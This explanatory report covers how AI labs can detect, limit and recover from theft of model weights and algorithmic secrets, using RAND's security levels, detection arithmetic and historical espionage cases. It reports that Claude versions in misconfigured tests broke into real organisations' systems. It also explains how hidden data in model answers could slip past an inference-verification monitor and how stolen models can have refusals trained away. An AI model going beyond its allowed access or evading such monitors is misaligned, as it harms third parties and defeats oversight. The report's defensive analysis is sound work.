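# Recovering from stolen AI model weights and algorithmic secrets, and moving an AI lab to a secure footing

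## What can be stolen from an AI lab, and what would recovery mean?

Companies that train advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have two assets that a rival company or a foreign government would gain a lot from copying. Model weights are the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model. Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished techniques and know-how that let a lab build better or cheaper models. By the time a lab decides to take theft seriously, someone may already have copies, and stronger security takes time to build while competitors keep working.

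This kind of theft is usually called exfiltration. NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as the "unauthorized transfer of information from a system". The same wording appears in *Exfiltration* (2025), a glossary entry from OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source software security. Under this definition, the transfer must be unauthorized, but the person making it may be allowed to read the data. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to insiders, so a researcher who opens a file every day for work still steals it by passing it to a competitor.

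### Model weights

A neural network, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, turns text into numbers and puts them through billions of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training adjusts them, over weeks or months on thousands of chips, until the network's predictions are good, and the lab then saves them in a file. To run the model, the lab loads that file onto chips and does the calculations. The output depends on the weights and on the architecture, which is the plan for what to calculate and in what order, so a copy running on someone else's chips works exactly as well as the original.

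*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report from a nonprofit research organisation, focuses on weights partly because a single file holds the results of a lab's spending on computing power, training data and algorithmic improvements. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. Running a large language model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). At that price, the money spent training GPT-4 would buy about 16 trillion tokens of output. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, but may be able to work it out from the structure of the weights.

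A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the lab's service keeps answering customers at the same speed and quality. Any sign of the theft would be elsewhere, for instance in records of network traffic.

The lab does lose control over how the model is used. While a model runs only on the lab's own servers, staff can watch how people use it, block requests and close accounts. They can also train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Sella Nevo, first author of RAND's report, explained in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that a thief who runs the model independently avoids the lab's monitoring, blocks and account closures, and can remove the refusals with a little further training.

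In 2024, RAND counted one case of a leading model leaking beyond recall, or two on a looser reading. The leak that made the news was of Llama, a model Meta developed in 2023. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that Meta was giving the weights to almost anyone who asked and planned to publish them. The case illustrates that leaked weights stay leaked, but it is weak evidence of how a lab that guarded its weights closely would fare.

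### Algorithmic secrets

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, also at RAND, call these secrets "algorithmic insights" and define them as novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems. They exclude weights, raw datasets and anything already common knowledge in the field. Their examples are all public now, because outsiders can't list what a lab is currently hiding, but each would once have been worth stealing.

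One algorithmic advance is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the lab trains the first model to produce answers that score well. This made language models far more useful as assistants. Another example is scaling laws, formulas that link a model's performance to its size, its data and the computing power used to train it. A later scaling result showed that many labs had been making their models too big and training them on too little data, so a lab that knew this early could get a better model for the same money. A third example, the mixture-of-experts design, saves computation by sending each piece of text through only part of the network.

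Small ideas like these add up. According to figures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

Model weights take up far more storage than algorithmic secrets. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, compares two terabytes of weights with one kilobyte of important secrets, about a page of text at most. It puts the ratio at around a million, but the two figures give two billion. One kilobyte is at the small end of the range for secrets, since a complete training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which are much harder to steal than an idea.

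Weights and secrets differ just as much in where they are kept. A lab can keep its weights on a limited set of guarded servers, while its secrets are in source code, design documents, chat messages, slides for management and the memories of the people who use them. Dean estimated in 2025 that around 1,000 employees at a leading US lab had fairly broad access to algorithmic insights and could probably reproduce them from memory. The most valuable ideas also tend to be compact. Experts at a RAND workshop gave the example of the attention mechanism, the core of the transformer architecture used in modern language models, which could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

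Stolen weights and stolen training methods also differ in their use to a thief. Weights are a finished product, while a training method produces nothing until the thief applies it, which takes chips, data and engineers. A thief who has these can use the method on one generation of models after another, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that this makes some insights worth more than any single model. A criminal group with rented hardware could do damage with stolen weights, but could do little with a recipe for training a frontier model except sell it. A well-funded rival lab would want both.

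In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short and admittedly hasty blog post, Banerjee thinks that stealing a model's weights gives a thief few of the lab's algorithmic secrets, because weights reveal the architecture and little else about how the lab made the model. The exception is a model trained on the lab's internal documents, which a thief might get secrets out of by asking it questions. Banerjee also suspects that anyone skilled enough to reach the weights has probably taken many of the secrets already. That seems right, because chat channels are much less well guarded than weight servers.

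### RAND's scales for attackers and defences

The security a lab needs depends on who is attacking it. RAND sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind a single operation. The security levels, SL1 to SL5, describe defences for weights that should stop attacks in the class with the same number. The insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, do the same for algorithmic secrets.

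| Level | Attacker (OC) | People | Time | Budget for one operation | Aim of the matching SL and ISL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Likely to stop amateur attempts |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy openings | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Likely to stop most such attempts |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million | Likely to stop syndicates or insiders |
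| 4 | Leading state agencies, standard operations | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million | Likely to stop most standard operations |
| 5 | The most capable states, top-priority operations | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion | Could plausibly claim to stop most top-priority operations |

The numbers are rough thresholds along a continuum. Insiders fit the third row poorly, since a disgruntled researcher has access but no team or million-dollar budget. RAND put them there because defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against a syndicate. The budgets at levels 4 and 5 exclude the infrastructure a state has built over decades, so one more operation costs the state far less than it would cost a newcomer.

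The step from SL4 to SL5 matters most for a leading lab. The top cyber powers can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. A lab at SL4 should therefore withstand a foreign intelligence service's routine operations, but may not if it becomes the service's top priority. RAND is noticeably more cautious in its wording about SL5 than about the lower levels.

A lab need not sit at the same level for both assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that aims for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its insights, because it thinks attackers are likelier to go after the weights. (They write "WSL" for the weight levels, which are otherwise the same as the SLs of 2024.)

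RAND's 2024 report aimed to give companies and policymakers a shared understanding of how particular security measures translate into actual security. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, catalogued 38 ways of getting at weights, estimated which attackers could manage each one, and drew up a benchmark set of defences for each level of attacker. The 2026 report, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published in July, had a similar aim and applied the method to algorithmic secrets with the help of 20 experts. It covers 44 routes, including six new ones specific to insights, such as getting an employee to reveal them in conversation. It sets out what a lab would need to do to protect a given insight against a given attacker, and leaves the lab to decide which insights deserve the effort.

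RAND's 2024 report and the 2026 paper are both about prevention. The RAND report excludes planning for harm after a theft, and the 2026 paper does not estimate the damage from losing any particular insight.

### Five meanings of recovery

In most of computing, recovery means restoring a backup. NIST's cybersecurity centre used this meaning in its guides on data integrity, in which the victim of an attack that altered or destroyed files restores the data to a point before the attack. Fisher, Craft and colleagues (2024) found in *Data Confidentiality* that this definition does not work when the attacker has only read and copied the data. No process can undo the disclosure, and no method guarantees the return of every copy.

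After a theft from an AI lab, "recovery" could mean getting the copy back, learning that the theft happened, stopping the thief from using the copy, limiting the harm, or restoring the lab's lead by protecting what it develops next.

A lab cannot get stolen weights back once a copy has left its control. A thief who hands over a disk of weights may have kept another copy, and the lab cannot prove that no copy exists anywhere in the world. The idea of getting algorithmic secrets back hardly makes sense, since a person cannot return what they remember. If an intruder has gathered the weights on a machine inside the lab's network but not yet sent them out, the lab can still delete that copy. If the thief got only an encrypted copy, without the keys, Fisher and colleagues regard it as effectively unusable.

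The other four meanings do not require anyone to prove that no copy exists, which is why they remain open questions.

Theft of weights should be easier to detect than theft of algorithmic secrets. RAND expected the size of weights to make unauthorised copying easier to notice, since terabytes of data have to be sent over a network or carried out on a device. Algorithmic secrets can be passed on in conversation, which leaves no such trail. For either asset, finding no trace of a theft doesn't prove that none happened. How strongly it suggests that depends on what records the lab kept and how skilled the intruder was.

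The lab cannot remotely shut down a stolen model running on someone else's machines, but the thief needs chips to run a large model. Banerjee doubts that a state such as Russia could make money by selling public access to a stolen model, because such a state lacks the hardware to compete on price. Quiet use inside a research programme or an intelligence agency would need less hardware and be harder for outsiders to detect. If the thief stole a training method, there is no separate copy to shut down, because the thief's engineers have absorbed the method into the way they work.

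A lab can limit the harm even while the thief goes on using the model, but it first has to know which harm it is worried about. Fisher and colleagues have financial and reputational damage in mind. Nevo's main fear was that someone would use a stolen model to do something terrible. In that case, Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris, it doesn't help that the company has a more capable model a few months later, since the stolen one can still do what it could before.

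Restoring the lead means accepting that the stolen copy can't be recovered and relying on the lab's next models to overtake it, which works only if the thief can't steal those too. This is fairly straightforward for weights, because the file is a snapshot that doesn't improve by itself, although a thief with a good research team can build on it. It is harder for secrets, because the thief can also use a stolen method in its own next models. A lab that secures only its future weights has not removed that advantage. It would also have to find new methods and keep them secret.

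## Can a lab prove that its weights have not already been copied?

A lab cannot prove outright that its weights have not been copied. It would need complete and unaltered records of every route by which the weights could have left, going back to the first day of training, and it is hard to imagine a working company that has those. Proving that a theft did happen is easier, since one log entry showing the weights being sent to an unknown server would be enough. A lab can still gather evidence that no theft occurred, and the value of that evidence depends mostly on how likely the lab would have been to notice one.

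### What a lab can examine

Investigators would probably start with the access logs of the systems that store the weights. A good log shows which account opened or copied a file, when, and from which machine. They can compare this with the list of people and programs that needed the file, and follow up any access that this doesn't explain, such as an account that read the weights while its owner was on holiday. But logs record accounts, so an intruder using a stolen password appears in them as the employee.

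Records of outbound traffic can show how many bytes left over the network and where they went, even if encryption hides their contents. For copies carried out by hand, the lab can check records of drives plugged into servers, backup disks, retired hardware, and entries to the server room. It can also review staff activity, such as whether someone opened files unrelated to their project or downloaded a lot of material shortly before resigning.

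In 2026, Anthropic searched about 481 million stored transcripts, looking for misbehaving models rather than stolen weights (Stan, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, 2026). In some cybersecurity tests, versions of its model Claude were supposed to break into a simulated network, but a misconfigured test environment gave them access to the real internet, and they broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026) attributes this partly to "a failure of operational security". The search found four such tests. Anthropic disclosed three of them on 30 July, and a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a US congressman, dates the earliest case to April. The fourth became public only in September (Muncaster, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, 2026). The stored transcripts allowed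 Anthropic to find incidents months after they happened, but its first announcement did not include the fourth.

### Why finding nothing is weak evidence

Companies often delete detailed logs after some months, because storing them costs money. If a lab keeps its logs for 90 days, a search in December can't find any record of someone copying the weights in June. How long a lab needs to keep its logs depends on how long intruders tend to stay hidden, and in other fields some have stayed hidden for years.

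An intruder with administrator rights may also be able to alter or delete logs. A lab can guard against this by immediately sending each entry to a separate system where entries can be added but not changed or deleted. This protects new entries, but the lab can trust older logs only as much as it trusts everyone who could have edited them.

Large transfers are also normal at an AI lab. The lab saves the model repeatedly during training, and each saved version is a large file that needs the same protection as the final one. The lab then copies the finished weights to many servers, sometimes in another company's data centres. A two-terabyte transfer in the middle of the night, which would stand out at a law firm, may be a routine update at an AI lab. Investigators therefore have to know what every legitimate transfer looked like before they can pick out a bad one.

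New monitoring reveals little about past theft unless the thief is still active. A lab that installs excellent sensors in January and sees nothing suspicious by March has some evidence about those months, but very little about the previous year.

The break-ins by Claude also show that a victim can fail to notice an intruder. Two of the three organisations in the first disclosure said they had not detected the activity before Anthropic contacted them, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. With only three organisations, whose defences are unknown, these cases can't show how well an AI lab would detect a break-in.

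### How long the file takes to leave

The size of the weights helps the defender more when the connection is slower. Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits. At one gigabit (a billion bits) per second, the file takes about 4.4 hours to send, so a thief could copy the weights overnight. At one megabit (a million bits) per second, it takes about 185 days.

| Limit on outbound data | Most that can leave in a day | Time to send 2 terabytes |
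|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 10.8 terabytes | 4.4 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.08 terabytes | 44 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 108 gigabytes | 18.5 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 10.8 gigabytes | 185 days |

These times are for a thief who uses the whole connection, which would crowd out the lab's own traffic and probably draw attention. A thief who uses a tenth of the capacity needs ten times as long.

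A slow theft gives the lab more chances to notice it. Suppose the security team has a 1% chance of spotting the transfer on any given day. The overall chance of spotting it is then about 0.2% if the transfer takes 4.4 hours, 17% if it takes 18.5 days, and 84% if it takes 185 days.

A limit that was already in place also helps show whether the weights were copied in the past. If a lab finished training a model 60 days ago and kept it behind a one-megabit-per-second limit the whole time, at most 648 gigabytes could have left over that connection, which is less than a third of the file. This is about as close to proof as a lab can get, but it covers only that one connection and holds only if nobody tampered with the limit. Compression weakens the argument further. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, January 2026) estimates that it could cut the time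 for such a theft from months to days.

The lab also can't set the limit too low, because it has to serve customers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) notes that companies serving models often have to let hundreds of gigabytes a day flow in and out of their data centres. A service that sends out 300 gigabytes a day needs a connection of at least 28 megabits per second, and two terabytes would fit through that in a week. A strict limit therefore suits storage systems that customers never touch, but it is much harder to apply to the servers that answer customers, which also hold a working copy of the weights.

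### Checking a model's answers for hidden data

An intruder who controls one of those servers could try to hide pieces of the weights inside ordinary-looking answers (steganography). Simple filters can catch an answer full of strange numbers, but a careful intruder would write text that reads normally. In November 2025, Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, proposed a way to check answers for hidden weights.

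The method relies on a language model's output being nearly reproducible. At each step the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software uses a random number to choose one. Those random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. With the same model, prompt and seed, the software should choose the same tokens again.

The lab therefore records every prompt, answer and seed. An isolated server runs a random sample of these records through a trusted copy of the model and compares the resulting tokens with the recorded ones. An intruder who hides data in an answer has to change some of its tokens, and those won't match. Checking an answer takes less computing time than producing it, because the server can process the whole text in one pass instead of writing it one token at a time.

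Honest answers don't match perfectly either. Computers round off numbers, and the rounding errors depend on details such as how many requests a chip is handling at once. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks. Rinberg and colleagues found that about 2% of tokens could change in this way. They scored each token by how plausibly an honest computation, with its rounding errors, could have produced it, and flagged those that scored too low.

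An intruder who wants to avoid being flagged can then hide data only in the near-ties, where the checker would accept more than one token. Choosing among *A* acceptable tokens conveys at most log₂ *A* bits, so a position with two acceptable tokens can carry one bit and a position with only one carries nothing. If 2% of positions have two acceptable tokens and the rest have one, a thousand tokens can carry about 20 bits. Without any check, the intruder could choose freely from a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens and hide about 17 bits per token. The real gap is probably smaller, because an intruder could look for prompts that produce more near-ties. Rinberg and colleagues leave open how much that would help.

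They tested the method on four openly available models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from a collection of real chatbot conversations. With the largest model, about 0.1% of honest tokens got the most suspicious score possible, so they added a second check on whether the token was among the model's own top choices. With both checks, an intruder could leak less than 0.5% as much data through the largest model as without them, which makes a theft at least 200 times slower. In their example, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The 0.5% is a calculated upper limit on what an intruder could send without being flagged, not a measured rate of catching simulated thieves.

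The false-alarm rate is less clear. Rinberg and colleagues put it below 1% in their abstract and at 0.01% in their introduction. If the rate applies to single tokens, as the experiments suggest, a million honest tokens would produce up to 10,000 false alarms at the higher rate and 100 at the lower. A security team would have to combine the scores by user, server or day before acting on them, and the paper leaves that choice to the team.

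The guarantee also holds only if the checking server is free of intruders, the log is complete, and any tampering with the log is visible. Nobody outside the checking system must be able to predict or influence which answers it will sample, and no answer must be able to leave the data centre without a matching prompt. The method doesn't cover someone who carries off hardware, uploads the weights from a developer's laptop, or leaks information through side channels such as the timing of responses.

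The main obstacle to checking for past theft is the need for recorded seeds. A lab could in principle run the check on last year's traffic if it kept the prompts, answers, seeds and software versions, but if it only starts recording seeds today, it can't check earlier traffic.

### How much silence should reassure a lab

A lab that searches everything it has and finds no sign of theft should lower its estimate of the chance that its weights have been copied, but not to zero. Suppose thieves have copied the weights at 30 of 100 labs in the same position, and each of those 30 had a 60% chance of noticing. We would expect 18 to know about the theft and 12 not to. The other 70 had no theft to notice, so 82 labs would find nothing, and 12 of those would have had their weights copied. A lab that finds nothing should therefore lower its estimate from 30% to about 15%.

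If 30 of 100 labs have had their weights stolen and the chance of noticing a theft is only 20%, then 6 labs know about the theft and 24 don't. That leaves 94 labs with nothing to report, 24 of which have had their weights stolen. A search that finds nothing therefore lowers a lab's estimated chance of theft only from 30% to about 26%.

In general, if the estimate beforehand is *p* and the chance of noticing a theft is *d*, the probability of theft after finding nothing is

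*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

The 30% is an illustration, and nobody has good data for it. A lab could use its own figure. Starting from 30%, it would need about a 98% chance of noticing a theft before finding no evidence of one could lower the estimate to 1%. The formula also ignores false alarms, which would complicate the calculation.

When a lab finds nothing, the remaining risk comes mostly from the most capable attackers, because they are the hardest to notice. Using the same chance of noticing for every attacker hides this. Suppose criminals or careless insiders committed 20 of the 30 thefts, and the lab notices 80% of those, while a skilled state agency committed the other 10, and the lab notices 20% of those. The lab again misses 12 thefts, 4 from the first group and 8 from the second. Finding nothing is as reassuring overall as before, but the state agency now accounts for two thirds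 of the remaining risk, up from one third.

### What Anthropic's assurance could rest on

In October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup founded a few months earlier, revealed that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems. Cathedral was working within a programme that allows outsiders to test Anthropic's systems and report what they find. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents came in through other companies' software for administration, sales, human resources and IT. They reached salary details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

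Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral's agents had reached a limited set of systems, but said they never reached model weights, source code or customer conversations. A spokesperson told the Washington Post that monitoring had "flagged some of Cathedral's activity" before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic had cut off access the same day. The spokesperson also said the company had "no evidence" of anyone else exploiting the flaws (Tangermann, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, 2026).

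The assurance that Cathedral didn't reach the weights could be well founded. Anthropic knew who the intruder was, roughly when the intrusion happened and which systems were involved, so its investigators could check the weight servers' access logs for that period and whether the business software had any connection to those servers. They also had Cathedral's own report, although Anthropic says Cathedral did not disclose everything it had done. That complaint suggests that Anthropic's records contained activity missing from the report, which is a mildly encouraging sign about those records.

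The statement about other intruders is much weaker. Anthropic would be looking for unknown people at unknown times, partly in software that other companies run. The value of that search depends on how long the flaws had existed and how far back the logs go. Outsiders can't judge either, because nobody has publicly named the software or the flaws. Monitoring caught "some" of Cathedral's activity, and a spy would have had more reason to be careful than Cathedral, which planned to report its findings. If monitoring missed part of what Cathedral did, its chance of detecting a state agency trying to stay hidden in the same systems was probably well below 100%. By the arithmetic above, finding no evidence should then change the estimate only modestly.

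Some evidence favours Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Post's reporting, Cathedral first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Anthropic also disabled the affected tools until the vendors confirmed a fix. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report for the Post and said that managing outside software is hard everywhere but that Anthropic could have done better.

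None of this establishes whether someone took the weights earlier by another route, and neither does Anthropic's statement about Cathedral. Outsiders also have trouble checking such statements. After the break-ins by Claude, Congressman Casar asked Anthropic for the logs, and his office complained in a follow-up letter that the company had not released them (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). A lab has decent reasons to keep raw logs private, since an attacker could learn from them how its defences work. Giving an independent reviewer access is a reasonable compromise, and in August Anthropic said it was planning such a review of those incidents with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

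### What is publicly known about stolen frontier weights

None of the best-known incidents up to early December 2026 is a confirmed theft of closely guarded weights from a leading lab. Meta's Llama weights leaked in 2023, but Meta was already sharing them widely. Less prominent cases or allegations may exist, and the known incidents can't include a theft that nobody noticed.

In April 2026, outsiders used a contractor's credentials to access Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had not released to the public. Someone with a stolen login can query a model but doesn't get a copy of its weights. The Slop's *Mythos breached by outsiders*, a secondhand account of reporting by Bloomberg and TechCrunch, describes people using the model and doesn't mention anyone copying the weights. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the intrusion had reached its own systems.

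The most serious public accusation came in September, when the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies of copying American models (Moon, *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, 2026). *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms Accused of Stealing* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that the agencies accused six companies and suspected the Chinese government might have known. The alleged method was distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers. This copies some of the other model's abilities without access to its weights, so it is a different kind of loss from weight theft. The October arrest over a recording device in an OpenAI conference room also concerned conversations rather than weights.

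There is better evidence that a theft was possible. In early December the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays the newspaper's finding that both companies were at or just below level 3 on RAND's scale, which leaves them open to skilled hackers working for a government. Brianna Rosen, a former official at the US National Security Council, told the newspaper that neither company fully met even level 3 (ynet, *חשש בארה"ב*, 2026). A lab that can't reliably keep a state agency out probably can't count on noticing the attack afterwards either, though stopping and noticing an attack are different tasks.

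The public has even less evidence than the lab, because a lab that discovers a theft may keep quiet about it. In the earlier example, the initial estimate was 30% and the lab had a 60% chance of noticing a theft. If labs disclose only half of the thefts they notice, outsiders have a 30% chance of hearing about a theft that has happened. Noticing no theft lowered the lab's estimate to about 15%, but hearing no announcement lowers the public's only to about 23%.

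## How long have major thefts of secrets gone unnoticed?

No theft of closely guarded weights has been confirmed, so the best guide to how long one could stay hidden is the theft of other secrets. Four cases from outside AI have useful records, although those on the F-35 fighter are thin. Where the dates are known, the victims took between one and about ten years to learn of the loss. In at least three of the four cases, the first sign came from outside the system or laboratory that held the secret.

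| What the thieves took | When | When the victim knew | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb research | About 1944 to 1946 | 1949 to 1955, depending on the spy | Decrypted Soviet telegrams, a courier's arrest, an FBI informant |
| F-35 design data | At least 2007 to 2008 | Not public; the press reported it in April 2009 | Not public |
| CIA hacking tools | Spring 2016 | March 2017 | WikiLeaks announced that it had them |
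| Microsoft signing key | Unknown, between 2016 and May 2023 | June 2023 | A customer noticed odd access to its email |

### Soviet spies at Los Alamos

The United States designed its first atomic bomb during the Second World War at Los Alamos, a secret laboratory in New Mexico. At least four people there spied for the Soviet Union: Klaus Fuchs, David Greenglass, Theodore Hall and Oscar Seborer. The National Security Agency's *Venona Story* (2019) describes how American codebreakers began tracing Fuchs because of a Soviet mistake.

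The US Army had been collecting encrypted Soviet telegrams since 1939 and began studying them in February 1943. Soviet clerks replaced words with numbers from a codebook, then added random numbers from a pad that only the sender and receiver had. This encryption is unbreakable if nobody uses a page of the pad twice. But the makers of the pads had duplicated some pages, and when two messages use the same random numbers, subtracting one message from the other cancels those numbers out.

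Fuchs went undetected for at least four years after a Soviet telegram of April 1945 called his information on the bomb "of great value". In December 1946 the linguist Meredith Gardner read part of a two-year-old telegram that listed leading scientists on the bomb project. The telegrams gave spies cover names, and investigators didn't match two of those names to Fuchs until the summer of 1949. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb that year. British authorities arrested Fuchs in February 1950, and his courier led the FBI to Greenglass in June.

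The telegrams also exposed Hall, but the US government never prosecuted him. It had too little other evidence, and it didn't want to reveal the codebreaking in court, according to the US Department of Energy's history *The Venona Intercepts*. The public learned about Hall only in 1995.

Seborer stayed hidden the longest. *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) traces the FBI's first hint to November 1954, when an informant in the American Communist Party overheard someone ask how to spell "Seborer". The following year a party lawyer told the informant that Seborer had been in New Mexico and had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb". Seborer had left the country in 1951. Navy officials had flagged him as a security risk before then because of his communist associations, but nobody was investigating him for espionage. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Story of Oscar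 Seborer* suggests he knew a lot about the bomb's firing circuit and far less than Fuchs about everything else.

Nobody has established how many spies there were. The codebreakers could read 49% of the 1944 telegrams from the KGB's New York office to Moscow, but only 15% of those from 1943 and 1.8% of those from 1942. Some cover names linked to atomic espionage remain unidentified, including PERS, an important source. Haynes and Klehr's book *Venona* (1999) counts 349 people in the United States whom the decrypted telegrams tie to Soviet intelligence, and concludes that the unread telegrams probably mentioned many more.

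### Design data for the F-35

In April 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that spies had copied several terabytes of data on the F-35 fighter jet, then in development and the Pentagon's most expensive weapons programme. The newspaper relied on current and former officials, according to *Spies breach Pentagon fighter-jet project* (2009). The intruders reportedly got in through the networks of two or three contractors. Scientific American's *Unknown hackers steal details on U.S. Joint Strike Fighter project* repeats the Journal's estimate that they had been inside since at least 2007.

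Investigators struggled to identify the stolen data because the thieves had encrypted it. SANS (2009), a security training organisation, put the loss at "tens of terabytes", well above the Journal's "several". According to The Conversation's *Hacking the secrets of Australia's Joint Strike Fighter*, a later Air Force investigation concluded that intruders had repeatedly breached the network of Lockheed Martin, the main contractor, but could not determine how many times.

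The Pentagon and Lockheed played the story down at first. Lockheed said it knew of no breach of classified information, but Fox News pointed out that this did not deny the loss of less sensitive data. Four years later Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's head of acquisitions, told a Senate hearing that he was confident about the protection of classified material but "not at all confident" about unclassified material. Breaking Defense (2013) quotes him as saying that such thefts reduced the cost and time rivals needed for their own designs.

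It is still not publicly known when or how officials first noticed the F-35 theft. They may have seen the data after the thieves had it. According to a leaked NSA slide, China had taken more than 50 terabytes of data from US defence and government networks, including F-35 radar and engine secrets. The Washington Free Beacon reported that the NSA could tap foreign intelligence services and copy what they had collected from others. That ability would explain how the NSA could estimate the loss, but nothing public confirms that it first learned of the F-35 theft this way.

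### The CIA's hacking tools

On 7 March 2017, WikiLeaks announced that it had a collection of the CIA's hacking tools. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) concluded that an employee had taken them in the spring of 2016. The theft, which the task force called the largest data loss in the agency's history, therefore went unnoticed for about a year.

The tools were on a development network where the agency didn't monitor user activity and kept poor server records. Staff shared administrator passwords, and the agency had no effective controls on removable drives. The network had still passed its official certification. Because of the missing records, the task force could only estimate the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes.

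The task force also wrote that if the thief had given the tools to a foreign government and they had never been published, "we might still be unaware of the loss". It said the same was true of most data on the agency's other specialised systems. An AI lab should worry most about this kind of theft, which it might not discover.

### Microsoft's signing key

When someone logs in to an online service, the service issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key. Its servers accept any token with a valid signature, so anyone who steals the key can make tokens for other people's accounts. In 2023 a hacking group linked to China's government did this with a key that Microsoft had created in 2016. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let the group use it to open business and government mailboxes too.

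The official US investigation, the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), found that hackers got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The earliest access that Microsoft identified was on 15 May 2023, but the intrusion may have started earlier, because that date rests partly on logs that Microsoft normally kept for only 30 days.

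The State Department noticed the intrusion on 15 June, before Microsoft did. Its security team had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", for unusual programs opening mailboxes. The alert had given false alarms before, but the team investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft the next day. The alert relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence, and few if any of the other victims had that licence. Microsoft first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices, and did not realise until 26 June that someone had its key.

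So the victims learned about the stolen emails within weeks, but nobody knows when the hackers took the key. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how they got it. In September 2023 it published the one it thought most probable, in *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023). According to this hypothesis, a signing system crashed in April 2021, a snapshot of its memory accidentally included the key, and staff moved the snapshot to a less protected network, where the hackers reached it through an engineer's account. Microsoft admitted that it no longer had logs that could prove this. In March 2024 it added that it had never found a snapshot containing the key.

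If the theory is roughly right, the hackers had the key for about two years before anyone knew. The Board concluded that Microsoft did not know how or when the hackers got it. Whether they took other keys is also unresolved.

### What the industry's figures leave out

Security companies measure dwell time, the time between an intruder's entry and its discovery. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) by Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins, gives a median of 14 days for the company's 2025 cases, up from 11 the year before. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, heard from an outside organisation in 34%, and heard from the attackers in the other 14%.

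The overall median understates how long spies typically go unnoticed, because Mandiant's cases include many ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock up a victim's files and often announce themselves to demand payment. The median for espionage was 122 days. Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, malware built to stay hidden, lasted 393 days on average, more than four times the 90 days for which many companies keep their logs.

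Even the espionage figure is probably too low, because Mandiant can only count intrusions that someone found. Suppose victims eventually find 60 out of 100 intrusions, 30 within 14 days and 30 later. The published median would be 14 days, but the median for all 100 would be the time it took to find 50 of them, which could be months or years. If victims only ever found 40, there would be no median for all 100, because more than half would never be found.

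The share of victims who find an intrusion themselves also leaves out intrusions that are never discovered. Suppose, hypothetically, that victims eventually learn of 60 in every 100 intrusions. If they find the evidence themselves in 52% of those cases, they notice only about 31 in 100 intrusions unaided. A lab estimating its own chance of noticing a theft therefore shouldn't simply use 52%.

Missing logs further shorten the reported dwell times. An investigator with only 90 days of logs may date an intrusion from the earliest surviving trace, even if the intruder had been there for a year. A rising median can reflect better detection, because finding more old intrusions adds long dwell times to the statistics. Mandiant attributes the latest rise largely to espionage and to North Korean IT workers who got jobs under false pretences, but it's unclear whether there were more such cases or victims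 found more of them.

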